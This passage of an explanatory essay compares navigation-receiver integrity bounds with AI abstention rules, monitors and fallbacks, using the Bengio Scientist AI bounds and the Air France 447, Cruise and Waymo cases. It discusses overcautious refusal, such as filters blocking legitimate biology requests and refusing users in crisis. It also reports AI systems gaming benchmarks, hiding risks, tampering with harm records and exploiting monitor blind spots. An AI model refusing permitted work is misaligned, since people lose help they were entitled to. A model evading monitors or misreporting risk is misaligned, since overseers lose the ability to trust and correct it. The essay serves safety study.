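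The guarantees also weaken when no rule in the class fits all the data. If the best rule errs on a fraction η of cases both before and after the change, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no algorithm can in general keep errors and rejections below the order of √η. For an η of 1%, that is about 10%, apart from a constant factor. In Klivans and colleagues' setting, the error limit grows with λ, the smallest combined error rate that any single rule achieves on the old and new data. Developers cannot measure λ without labels for the new data.

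Changes after release matter most when the right answers change but the questions do not. Suppose people ask a language model who leads a certain country, and a new leader takes office. The questions look the same as before, so a test that examines only the inputs gives no reason to refuse them, and the model may go on naming the old leader. A monitor that compares the model's answers with the truth can detect these errors, but only after the model has made enough of them.

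## What can be bounded when the right model of the error is unknown?

A satellite receiver's protection level relies on a list of possible faults and an overbound on ordinary errors. Nobody has either for an AI agent that writes software or runs experiments. Its developers could instead keep many rival models of how its actions might go wrong, and use the worst prediction from the models that the data have not yet made implausible.

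In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive bounds of this kind. They call each model a theory. A theory gives a probability for everything the agent might observe, and for harm after each action it might take. The system rejects an action when the bound on its probability of harm exceeds a limit.

### Using the worst plausible theory

Suppose one of ten experts has the right theory, but nobody knows which one. Nine of them put the chance that an action causes harm at 0.1%, and the tenth puts it at 40%. The average is 4.1%, so a 5% limit on the average would allow the action. If the tenth expert is right, the true risk is eight times the limit. The highest estimate, 40%, is an upper bound on the true risk whichever expert is right.

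Real theories are not equally credible, so Bengio and colleagues weigh each theory τ by the data D:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) · P(D | τ)

Here P(τ) is the theory's prior, its probability before any data, and P(D | τ) is the probability of the observed data under the theory. The result, P(τ | D), is the theory's posterior.

The first bound is for independent observations from a source that never changes. The system picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. After enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than this theory's prediction. This is because the data eventually make the true theory the most probable one, and after that another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm.

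The result doesn't give the number of observations needed, which depends on how similar the theories are. If the true failure rate is 1% and a rival theory puts it at 2%, the data favour the truth by 100 to 1 after about 1,500 observations on average. For rates of 0.01% and 0.02%, this takes about 150,000. The developers don't know which theory is true, so they can't tell whether they have made enough observations.

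The second bound allows the data to change over time. The system ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If

α < δ · P(true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory the system keeps

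The proof works like the betting tests for error rates, with the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior in place of the gambler's money. The chance that this reciprocal ever grows to 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory's posterior never falls below a twentieth of its prior, and the system always keeps the true theory if α is smaller than that.

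Each theory covers the whole sequence of observations, including any changes in it. A change after release therefore does not invalidate the bound, as long as one of the theories gives the right probabilities for it.

### How small α has to be

With 1,024 equally likely theories, the true one has a prior of about 0.00098. For δ = 0.05, α must be below about 0.00005, so the system drops a theory only after the data have cut its posterior to less than a twentieth of its starting value. The risk budget of a satellite-guided landing is one in ten million. To meet it, α would have to be below about one in ten billion, and the data would have to cut a theory's posterior by a factor of more than ten million before the system dropped it.

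A realistic set of theories would be much larger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a broader design, called Scientist AI, that favors theories that fit the data and are simpler, for example those with shorter descriptions. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, a true theory of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and α must be below 4 × 10⁻³².

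### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested their rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are randomly on or off, and the agent can see them. A lever's average payout is the number of its active features that appear on a hidden list, and each payout includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent has one theory for each of the 1,024 possible lists and initially treats them all as equally likely.

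If a single payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The best-paying levers are therefore also the most dangerous. The threshold equals the average payout of the best lever on a typical machine, which by calculation is about 4.1. An episode has at most 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes. They compared four rules for rejecting a lever:

- The first uses the bound for independent data, although the agent's choices make the data dependent.
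- The second uses the bound for changing data, with various values of α.
- The third averages the probability of an explosion over all theories, weighted by their posteriors.
- The fourth cheats by using the true theory.

With a strict limit, the cheating rule prevented nearly all explosions and the averaging rule prevented all of them. With a limit of 10% per step, even the cheating rule allowed many explosions. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93% chance of an explosion. Keeping the risk for the whole episode below 5% would require a limit of about 0.2% per step. Navigation engineers avoid this problem by setting the integrity risk for a whole approach.

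When α was close to 0, the second rule rejected almost every lever. At the first step, the system still keeps all 1,024 theories, including one in which every active feature of a given lever adds to the reward. For a lever with five active features, the calculated chance of an explosion is 14% on average over the theories but 81% under the worst one. With a limit of 10%, the rule therefore accepts only levers with at most two active features. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten levers qualifies, and the episode ends before the agent acts.

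When α was close to 1, the rule rejected few levers and the machine often exploded. At α = 1, the system keeps only the most probable theory. At α = 0.1, it starts with ten of the 1,024 theories, so the true one is among them in only about 1% of episodes. For levers with a true explosion probability of 50%, a large α usually gave too low a figure. At intermediate values of α, the rule performed about as well as averaging, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes fewer. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the second rule with a small α.

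The experiment favours the averaging rule because the researchers drew the hidden list from the distribution the agent used as its prior, so averaging over the theories gives the correct probability by construction. The guarantee for the worst plausible theory is more useful when the prior is inaccurate, a case this experiment could not test.

### What the guarantee depends on

The true theory must be among those considered. If it is missing, even unlimited data may not help. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a system whose only two theories are that the coin is biased towards heads and that it is equally biased towards tails. The system's confidence keeps swinging between the two theories forever. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% under one theory and 30% under the other. Whenever one side is six tosses ahead, the system is 99.4% sure of a wrong theory. After 100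 tosses, one side is at least six ahead in 62% of runs.

Harm must also have a definition, or at least leave traces in the data. The developers don't need to write a formal safety rule, but they do need a process that produces information about harm, which the paper leaves to future work. Even with such a process, the theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" fit the data equally well as long as the records are correct. If someone tampers with the records, the second theory will start to fit the data better. With a small enough α, the system very probably keeps both theories until then. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the system could reject the action that would lead to tampering.

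The third condition is that the computation must be feasible. The experiment could check all 1,024 theories, but nobody can check every theory of the real world. The system would need to estimate the posteriors and find the worst plausible theory before each action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to do both. They list as open problems that the networks will make errors and that an agent may learn to propose the actions whose risk the networks underestimate. They also ask whether a system could work with partial theories, since a complete theory of the world would be too large to use. Finally, they ask how to turn a safety rule in ordinary language into a statement that can be assigned a probability.

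The first item on Bengio and colleagues' list is excessive caution. However much data the system has, some simple theory may fit all of it and still predict that a harmless action is dangerous. If the system rejects the action for that reason, it may never collect the data that would refute the theory. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

### What LawZero has added since

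LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing the Scientist AI design. Its main component is a neural network called the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true given all the training data. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that such a network can be safe if its training never rewards it for the consequences of its predictions.

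The Predictor also checks its own answers and the actions that other AI systems propose. It withholds an answer that would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount compared with abstaining. If the limit is a doubling of the odds, an answer may carry a risk of up to two in a million when abstaining carries a risk of one in a million, and up to about 18% when abstaining carries a risk of 10%.

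The Predictor approximates an average over theories, whereas the 2024 rule searches for the worst plausible one. In the committee example, the Predictor would output about 4%. The average is easier to compute, but it is not an upper bound on the true risk.

The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, which is that training might happen to produce a Predictor that systematically hides risks. It states:

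probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C · R

R is the highest probability, across all levels of training error, that a Predictor picked at random from those at the same level is dangerous. C is the largest factor by which training may increase that probability. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate either number, but they argue that R is small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training does not reward such errors.

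They exclude honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, which a protection level has to cover. Their guarantee is relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it doesn't help if the data don't reveal a hazard. They also assume that at least one of the possible theories is correct, and defend this on the grounds that a theory may be any text, mathematics or computer program of any length. They specify what preparing the training data must achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

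### Learners that must be right or say "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study a stricter requirement. For every input, a learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", and it is shown the right answer when it says "I don't know". A run fails if any answer is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of times the learner says "I don't know" must also be limited. An adversary may choose the order of the inputs, so exchangeability is not required.

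If there are finitely many possible rules and the answers contain no noise, the learner can keep a list of all rules that fit the answers so far. When the rules on the list all agree on a new input, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know" and is shown the right answer, which eliminates at least one rule. With |H| rules at the start, it says "I don't know" at most |H| − 1 times.

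For example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One unknown guest always starts a fight, unless another unknown guest, a peacemaker, is also there. With 20 guests, there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner says "I don't know" on at most 379 evenings. A learner that memorised the outcome for each group of guests might have to say "I don't know" about a million times.

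A learner needs more data when observations are noisy. By Hoeffding's bound, it needs about 18,400 tosses to estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and about 184 million to estimate it to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

As with the plausible theories, the right rule must be on the list. Even when it is, a learner allowed no mistakes can have to say "I don't know" very often. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider a class of rules that each make exactly one input positive. With about a million inputs, a learner allowed no mistakes could have to say "I don't know" about a million times before it identifies the positive one. If it is allowed one mistake, it never has to say it, because it can answer "negative" until it is wrong.

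They prove that a few permitted mistakes help in every finite class. The learner follows the majority of the remaining rules if the minority is small, and otherwise says "I don't know". If the majority is wrong, only the small minority remains. For a million possible rules, their formulas give:

| Permitted mistakes | Most times the learner says "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | About 1,400 |
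| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | About 126 |

This tradeoff is worthwhile if a mistake is, say, ten times as bad as an abstention, but it is no use when a single mistake could be irreparable.

### Asking for help before an irreversible error

Suppose an agent has two untried actions, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent disaster. It cannot learn which is which on its own without risking disaster, so it needs outside information. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give the agent a mentor who shows, on request, what they would do in the current situation. The goal is for the agent to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking for help in an ever smaller share of cases.

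If an agent asks for help on a share of steps that shrinks towards zero, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof of this result divides the possible situations into many sections, so that advice about one section gives no information about the others. For instance, an agent might face a million situations spread over 10,000 sections and ask for help 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and, if the safe action in each is random, takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. In the proof's construction, each wrong action could carry an average risk of only one in 40,000, but over 450,000 wrong actions a catastrophe is still practically certain.

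Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The first is that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn, for example because the class has finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated. The second is that advice carries over to similar situations. If the mentor took an action in situation x′, taking it in situation x is riskier than what the mentor would do in x by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

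The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action. It takes the predicted action if the mentor has shown it the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and asks for help otherwise. The learning algorithm keeps the number of wrong actions small, and the similarity check limits the damage each wrong action can do. As the number of steps T grows, the additional risk of catastrophe over the whole run and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero.

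Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents whose actions permanently change their situation and who must also earn rewards. The number of requests and the total reward lost compared with the mentor both grow roughly as:

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Here n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. If we ignore constant factors, this gives:

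| Dimensions | Share of steps with a request over 1 million steps | Increase in steps needed to halve this share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4 million times |
| 100 | 93% | 6 × 10⁶⁰ times |

With 100 dimensions, far fewer than a camera image has, the agent would effectively always ask. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of requests.

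They avoid the Bayesian calculations that make the plausible-theory bound hard to compute. But the agent needs a perfect measure of how far each new situation is from those in which it has asked for help, and reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is an unsolved problem. If the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it acts without asking, and the guarantee no longer applies.

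## What happens when a safety-critical system stops?

Rules for stopping or asking for help assume that something safe happens next. The agents that Plaut and colleagues study, for example, have a mentor who is always available. In practice, whether stopping is safe depends on the fallback. A driverless car can often stop at the side of the road, but an aircraft at cruising altitude has to keep flying, so a person or another system must take over.

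### A simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture is a standard engineering design for this. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the system, while a monitor checks whether the system is still within set limits. If it isn't, a simple controller that engineers can analyse much more thoroughly takes over. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes this kind of design under the name run-time assurance. The monitor serves the same purpose as the guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and the simple controller is the fallback.

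*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a similar arrangement for AI models, in which a controller combines the model's output with the monitor's verdict to produce a "safe output". One of its design principles is that the monitor and the model should not fail from the same cause. The fallback needs the same independence, because a simple controller cannot help if it relies on the same broken sensor.

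The switch also has to happen early enough. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its simple controller can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 16 metres to stop. If half a second passes before the brakes respond, the car covers another 7 metres, so the monitor must switch while the obstacle is still at least 23 metres away. If it switches later, the car hits the obstacle even though the simple controller works perfectly.

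People need more time to respond. In an analysis that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, the engineering firm Exponent cites studies in which drivers took about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to unexpected hazards at night. With a 3-second delay, the switch would have to happen 58 metres from the obstacle. The drivers in those studies were already at the wheel, and someone who was reading or dozing would presumably take longer.

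The more often a system needs its fallback, the more reliable the fallback must be. If a monitor switches to the fallback on one flight in 1,000, and the fallback fails once in every 100 uses, one flight in 100,000 ends in a failure. To reduce this to one flight in ten million, the fallback can fail only once in 10,000 uses. If a more cautious monitor switches ten times as often, the fallback can fail only once in 100,000 uses, although some of the extra switches will probably happen in easier situations.

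The three cases below show what can happen when automation stops or gives up control. No computed error bound triggered these stops, so the cases don't show whether a stopping rule based on such a bound would have been too strict or too loose.

### Air France 447: a sudden handover

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, explains the sequence in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The aircraft had three probes to measure airspeed, but ice crystals probably blocked them, and all three gave wrong readings within a few seconds of each other. The computers detected that the speeds were inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, which is when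 the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

The captain was resting, and two copilots were in the cockpit. One of them took the controls and raised the nose sharply.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left speed display is correct again, but the aircraft has climbed about 2,000 feet and lost about 50 knots |
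| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins, and the pilot keeps raising the nose |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The aircraft was still flyable when the autopilot disconnected. In a simulation of the first minute without pilot inputs, it rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. At first, doing almost nothing would have been a better fallback than what the pilot did.

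The BEA attributes his reaction largely to surprise. Neither copilot had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. The crew also had to work out what had gone wrong, because the display did not show that the computers had detected inconsistent speeds. It listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, in messages that changed quickly. Both copilots noticed that the speed indications were wrong, but neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

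The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it. It then stopped, although the stall continued, because the system treats its measurements of the wings' angle as invalid when the measured speed is below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid and the warning started again. The stall warning gave no alarm when it had no valid data, like a monitor that lets a model continue when labels stop arriving.

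Similar handovers had ended safely on other flights. The BEA studied 13 cases in which an A330 or A340 temporarily lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and every aircraft stayed within its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely. But four of the crews did not recognise the problem, and the BEA found no sign that any crew had followed the procedure. The BEA selected these cases because it had enough data on them, so adding the accident and counting one in 14 would not give a reliable failure rate. The 13 cases do show that a fallback can have a good record without working as its designers expected.

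In two of the 13 cases, the crew re-engaged an autopilot when two of the speeds agreed but were both wrong. Agreement between sensors is weak evidence that they are correct if ice can affect them in the same way. In December 2010, the European regulator EASA told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the speeds had been plausible for 30 seconds. The WAAS storm detector's eight-hour wait similarly prevents the service from returning too early.

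Air France had replaced the older type of probe on its A330s and A340s by 11 June 2009, and EASA later banned that type on both models. The airline also added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, high-altitude flight without the usual protections, and the approach to a stall. The BEA made 41 recommendations, including that EASA introduce surprise into training and study a dedicated warning for crews when the computers detect this kind of problem.

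### Cruise: a dangerous manoeuvre after the stop

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an unoccupied Cruise robotaxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the investigation reports to reconstruct what happened next. The robotaxi braked too late, hit her at about 30 km/h and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, began to move again at 1.83 seconds, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h before its final stop at 8.8 seconds. She survived with severe injuries.

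The second movement was itself a fallback, an attempt to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, in this case by leaving the traffic lane. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this condition is only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and other options may be safer. Leaving traffic is often sensible after a minor collision, but here it was the most dangerous option, and staying put would have avoided the dragging.

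Two errors led to this choice. The software classified the collision as a side impact, partly because the car's body hid the pedestrian from its laser sensors. The map also mislabelled the edge of the lane. According to Cruise's filing, this kept the software from recognising that the car was already in an acceptable place to stop. Exponent found no hardware or software failure that had caused the crash. The components worked as designed, but the design did not cover this situation.

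Cruise had sorted malfunctions into five degraded states, according to how well the car could still drive. In the mildest state, the car finished its shift. In the third it pulled over, in the fourth it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions, and in the fifth it stopped quickly in its lane. This ranking is useful when the car is malfunctioning, but in this crash the car could still drive normally and the danger was to the person underneath it.

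Another check ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, the software detected that the car was not moving as intended, and the car began to slow down 5.8 seconds after the impact. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. The software never identified the trapped pedestrian, but this check did not depend on tracking her. The incident shows why Kaakai and Raffi want a monitor that fails for different reasons than the system it monitors.

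Remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over and they could not help in time. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval before moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging.

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that one of the stated reasons was that it had not disclosed the dragging in a meeting the morning after the crash. A federal safety recall followed. Cruise shut down its public robotaxi service for an extended period, dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce.

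### Waymo: many cars needing help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo gave its own explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog delayed some responses and added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Its account does not include the number of requests,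 the waiting times or the number of cars that got stuck, so the size of the problem is unclear.

A calculation with invented figures shows how such a backlog can build up. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every 100 minutes, and each request takes half a minute of one person's time. Ten people can answer 20 requests a minute, twice as many as they normally receive. During a power cut, each car needs help after every 10 minutes of driving. The staff can still answer only 20 requests a minute, which is enough to keep 200 cars moving. The other 800 are waiting at any given moment, for an average of 40 minutes.

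Testing the cars one at a time would not reveal this problem. If each car stood still 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, about ten of the 1,000 would be stopped at any moment, and the chance of finding more than 30 stopped would be below one in ten million. That calculation does not apply when a common cause, such as a power cut, stops many cars at once. Stopped cars can also block each other, as the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted of some robotaxis. Staff may therefore have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

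Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was smaller. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. In the invented example, reducing the requests to one per hour of driving would cut the total to about 17 a minute, which ten people could handle. But it would also remove five out of six human checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often the staff correct a car's decision, which Waymo's account does not include.

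Waiting for a person could have prevented serious harm in the Cruise crash, but it contributed to a traffic jam in the power cut. A car rarely runs over a pedestrian, so making it wait for approval afterwards causes very little disruption. Dark traffic lights can affect a whole fleet within minutes, and the same rule can then overwhelm the people who give approval.

An AI model that many organisations use has the same weakness. If its provider withdraws it, they all need their fallbacks at once, just as all aircraft using WAAS lost vertical guidance in the storm of October 2003. An adversary may also try to cause a withdrawal, since *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) shows that an attacker can force a system to abstain.

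### What happens to the cases a model declines?

A limit on selective risk does not cover the declined questions. In Dong and Shinnou's experiments, for instance, nobody measured whether a person would have answered them correctly. The error rate of the model and its fallback together is:

total error rate = c · s + (1 − c) · q

Here c is the coverage, s is the selective risk and q is the fallback's error rate on the declined cases.

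In the earlier example with 1,000 test questions, the model could answer 600, with 40 errors. It would have got 140 of the other 400 wrong, or 35%. If a person answers those 400 instead, the total depends on how well that person does:

| Person's error rate on declined questions | Person's errors | Total errors in 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 60 |
| 15% | 60 | 100 |
| 35% | 140 | 180 |

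The model's selective risk is 6.7% in every row, but the whole service stays within a 10% limit only if the person gets at most 15% of the declined questions wrong. At 35%, abstaining prevents no errors. The person's average accuracy on all questions could be misleading, because the questions that are hard for the model may also be hard for people.

The workload can also be heavy. At five minutes each, the 400 questions take about 33 hours, or more than four working days. The workload can also rise suddenly when conditions change. When the share of hard questions rises from 10% to 50% in the earlier example, the model declines 3,000 of every 10,000 questions instead of 1,400, and 2,500 of those are hard instead of 500. The people who handle these questions then have more than twice as many, most of them difficult, and if they hurry, their error rate will probably rise.

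People spend some of their time on false alarms. Kaakai and Raffi built a monitor for a Renault factory, where a model helps an inspector find bad welds in photographs. The monitor raises an alarm when a photograph is too dark, too bright or too blurred for the model. On 11,000 test images, it detected 90% to 100% of the seriously degraded ones, depending on the type of defect, but 21% to 32% of its alarms were false.

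The share of false alarms would be higher if degraded images were rarer in the factory than in the test. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are degraded, and a monitor detects 95% of these but also raises an alarm for 2% of the good ones. It raises about 2,100 alarms, of which only 95 are real. An inspector who has seen 20 false alarms in a row may not look closely at the next one.

Kaakai and Raffi also expect inspectors to become less attentive because nearly all the welds are good. They did not measure this, but the BEA found something similar in aviation. In cruise, turbulence can briefly set off the stall warning when the usual protections are off, even though the aircraft is not in danger. Almost all the crews who heard the warning in comparable incidents considered it surprising and irrelevant. The BEA therefore thinks other crews could also have failed to react to the first brief warnings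 on Air France 447.

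## Should AI systems withdraw under the same rule as navigation receivers?

Aviation authorities decide in advance how large an error an operation can tolerate, how a receiver must bound its error, and what the crew does if guidance is lost. AI developers usually have only some of these in place, so they can't simply copy the stopping rule.

### Integrity monitoring and AI abstention compared

| | Satellite navigation | Abstention rules for AI models |
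|---|---|---|
| What the bound limits | The size of a position error, in metres | Usually the error rate among a model's answers |
| Cases it covers | The current position | The average over many questions |
| Fault model | A list of faults with assumed rates | Usually none, only the assumption that later questions resemble the test |
| Redundancy | More satellites than unknowns | Often none, since repeated answers come from the same model |
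| Time allowed for a warning | 6.2 seconds for WAAS | Usually no limit, and monitors may need hundreds of labelled cases |
| Continuity | A requirement, with a budget for false alarms | Researchers measure coverage but rarely guarantee it |
| Who validates the bound | Aviation authorities | Usually the developers or researchers who computed it |
| What takes over | Other navigation aids, a simpler approach or a broken-off landing | Often unspecified |

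A receiver computes its error bound from the satellites it is using at that moment, while a calibrated language model relies on evidence about past questions. In the talk *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) warns that the error can be arbitrarily large if a system is used mostly in situations that its training data covered poorly.

A navigation receiver also relies on past data for its fault rates, but its error bound includes the worst listed fault that its test could miss. Most abstention rules for AI systems don't allow for missed faults in this way, though the method for runway images does.

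Continuity matters more for AI agents than for models that answer single questions. Suppose an agent stops for help on 1% of the steps in a 200-step task. If the stops are independent, it finishes only 13% of such tasks without an interruption. To raise that to 95%, it could stop on at most one step in about 3,900. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new system may leave them in a worse state than if it had never started.

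Aviation authorities set each limit for a particular operation. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software as part of a function in a specific aircraft. According to Dietterich, general-purpose AI has no defined operating conditions outside narrow applications. A language model therefore can't have one tolerance limit for everything it does. A wrong number that is harmless in a quiz may be fatal in a drug dose, so a hospital that uses the model for doses needs its own limit.

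A developer can sometimes limit the damage without knowing the error rate. Bloomfield and Rushby describe viability domains, regions of operation in which a system stays safe and that people can check with a few external measurements. For example, a person can tell a good deal about an animal's health from its temperature, breathing and heart rate, without a model of its organs. For an AI agent that pays invoices, a conventional program could reject any payment above $500 and allow at most 20 payments a day. The agent could then lose at most $10,000 a day through wrong payments, whatever went wrong inside the model. This bound is closer to a protection level than an error rate is, because it limits the size of the harm.

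### Why a bound should decide

While an AI system is in use, its operators usually can't tell a good answer from a dangerously wrong one, and their experience is a poor guide to rare errors. Suppose a system is allowed to be wrong in one of 20,000 cases but is actually wrong in one of 2,000. Even a user who recognises every error has a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 1,000 cases. A worst-case error bound at least reflects how little evidence such a record provides.

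*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the science of measuring whether AI systems might escape human control as nascent, with no settled methods. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR but writes in a personal capacity, finds the risk hard to bound confidently even over a few months. If missing evidence counted in a system's favour, its developer would benefit from not looking for problems. Under the protection-level rule, the developer has to produce evidence before the system may operate.

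Taken literally, the rule would block almost any new technology, because nobody has data on it at first. Developers can often get this data by running the system alongside a person whose decisions are the ones acted on, and comparing the two. They can't do this for harms that arise only once a system has real power, so the rule could block use indefinitely where such harms are a concern. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be.

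A limit set in advance also helps people resist pressure to continue. Dietterich, following the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem in which organisations have to compensate for disturbances such as budget cuts and staff reductions. Systems tend to drift towards the edge of what is safe. Without a written limit, each small step in that direction looks reasonable, and an operator with paying customers has an incentive to judge the latest evidence sufficient.

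The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin has complained that version 3 of the AI company Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post about the company's policies, reproduces his complaint and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

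Some flexibility is reasonable because a limit can turn out to be wrong, and aviation authorities also revise theirs. But an airline can't raise the alert limit just because one of its aircraft has exceeded it. A developer that can change its own limit at any time has much less protection against its own incentives.

### Why a bound might be a bad guide

A loose bound makes systems withdraw even when they are safe. This happened with WAAS in the 2003 storm, when most of the positions it withdrew were probably good enough to use. Amodei describes a similar problem in his reply to Calvin. Anthropic wants its filters to catch almost every attempt to use its models for biological weapons, so they also block many legitimate requests, despite months of work to improve them. Biologists joke about the filters, and competitors advertise more permissive models. He thinks the threat is serious enough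 to justify this.

More evidence or a better error model can tighten a bound, as Yan and colleagues' mixture overbounds did for GPS, and so keep more systems running. Raising the limit would also keep more systems running, but it would admit larger errors. Tightening the bound requires evidence that nobody can yet collect for the rarest failures of language models.

Stopping may also be worse than continuing, as the crash of Air France 447 showed. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic considers declining to engage with a user in crisis a failure in itself. A model that refuses every question about suicide can score well on a test that counts refusals, yet leave someone without support or a referral to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. For biology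 and cybersecurity, it prefers that a model help with legitimate requests but withhold dangerous operational details.

This is a good argument against treating refusal as automatically safe, but it doesn't rule out a stopping rule that compares the model with its fallback. When a person is in crisis, handing over may be best if a trained counsellor answers immediately, but the model should probably keep talking if the fallback is an error message.

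Developers choose the test questions, the confidence level and what counts as an error, so they can also adjust these assumptions until a bound falls below the limit. Cotra warns that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that training may simply have taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Limits can change too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes since its previous report. Updated thresholds may be better, but they make reports harder to compare.

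A best estimate depends on assumptions just as much as a bound does, so abandoning bounds would not remove that dependence. Fixing the assumptions before the test and letting outsiders check them would help. The FAA both runs WAAS and measures its performance, so it isn't independent, but it publishes how large the errors were compared with their bounds.

An incorrect error bound can do more harm than no bound, because people rely on it. Suppose a system is wrong in one of 1,000 cases, and its users catch 80% of the errors by checking. One case in 5,000 then ends in an uncorrected error. If the developers wrongly certify an error rate below one in 10,000 and users stop checking, uncorrected errors become five times as common.

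Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses, which can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Some near misses don't appear in the system's own records. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. If someone jumps out of its way and ends up 2 metres away, the car records that it met the requirement. To recognise the near miss, an analyst must work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put. No method of detecting anomalies is guaranteed to find everything new, so this objection can be weakened but not fully answered.

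### A decision with numbers

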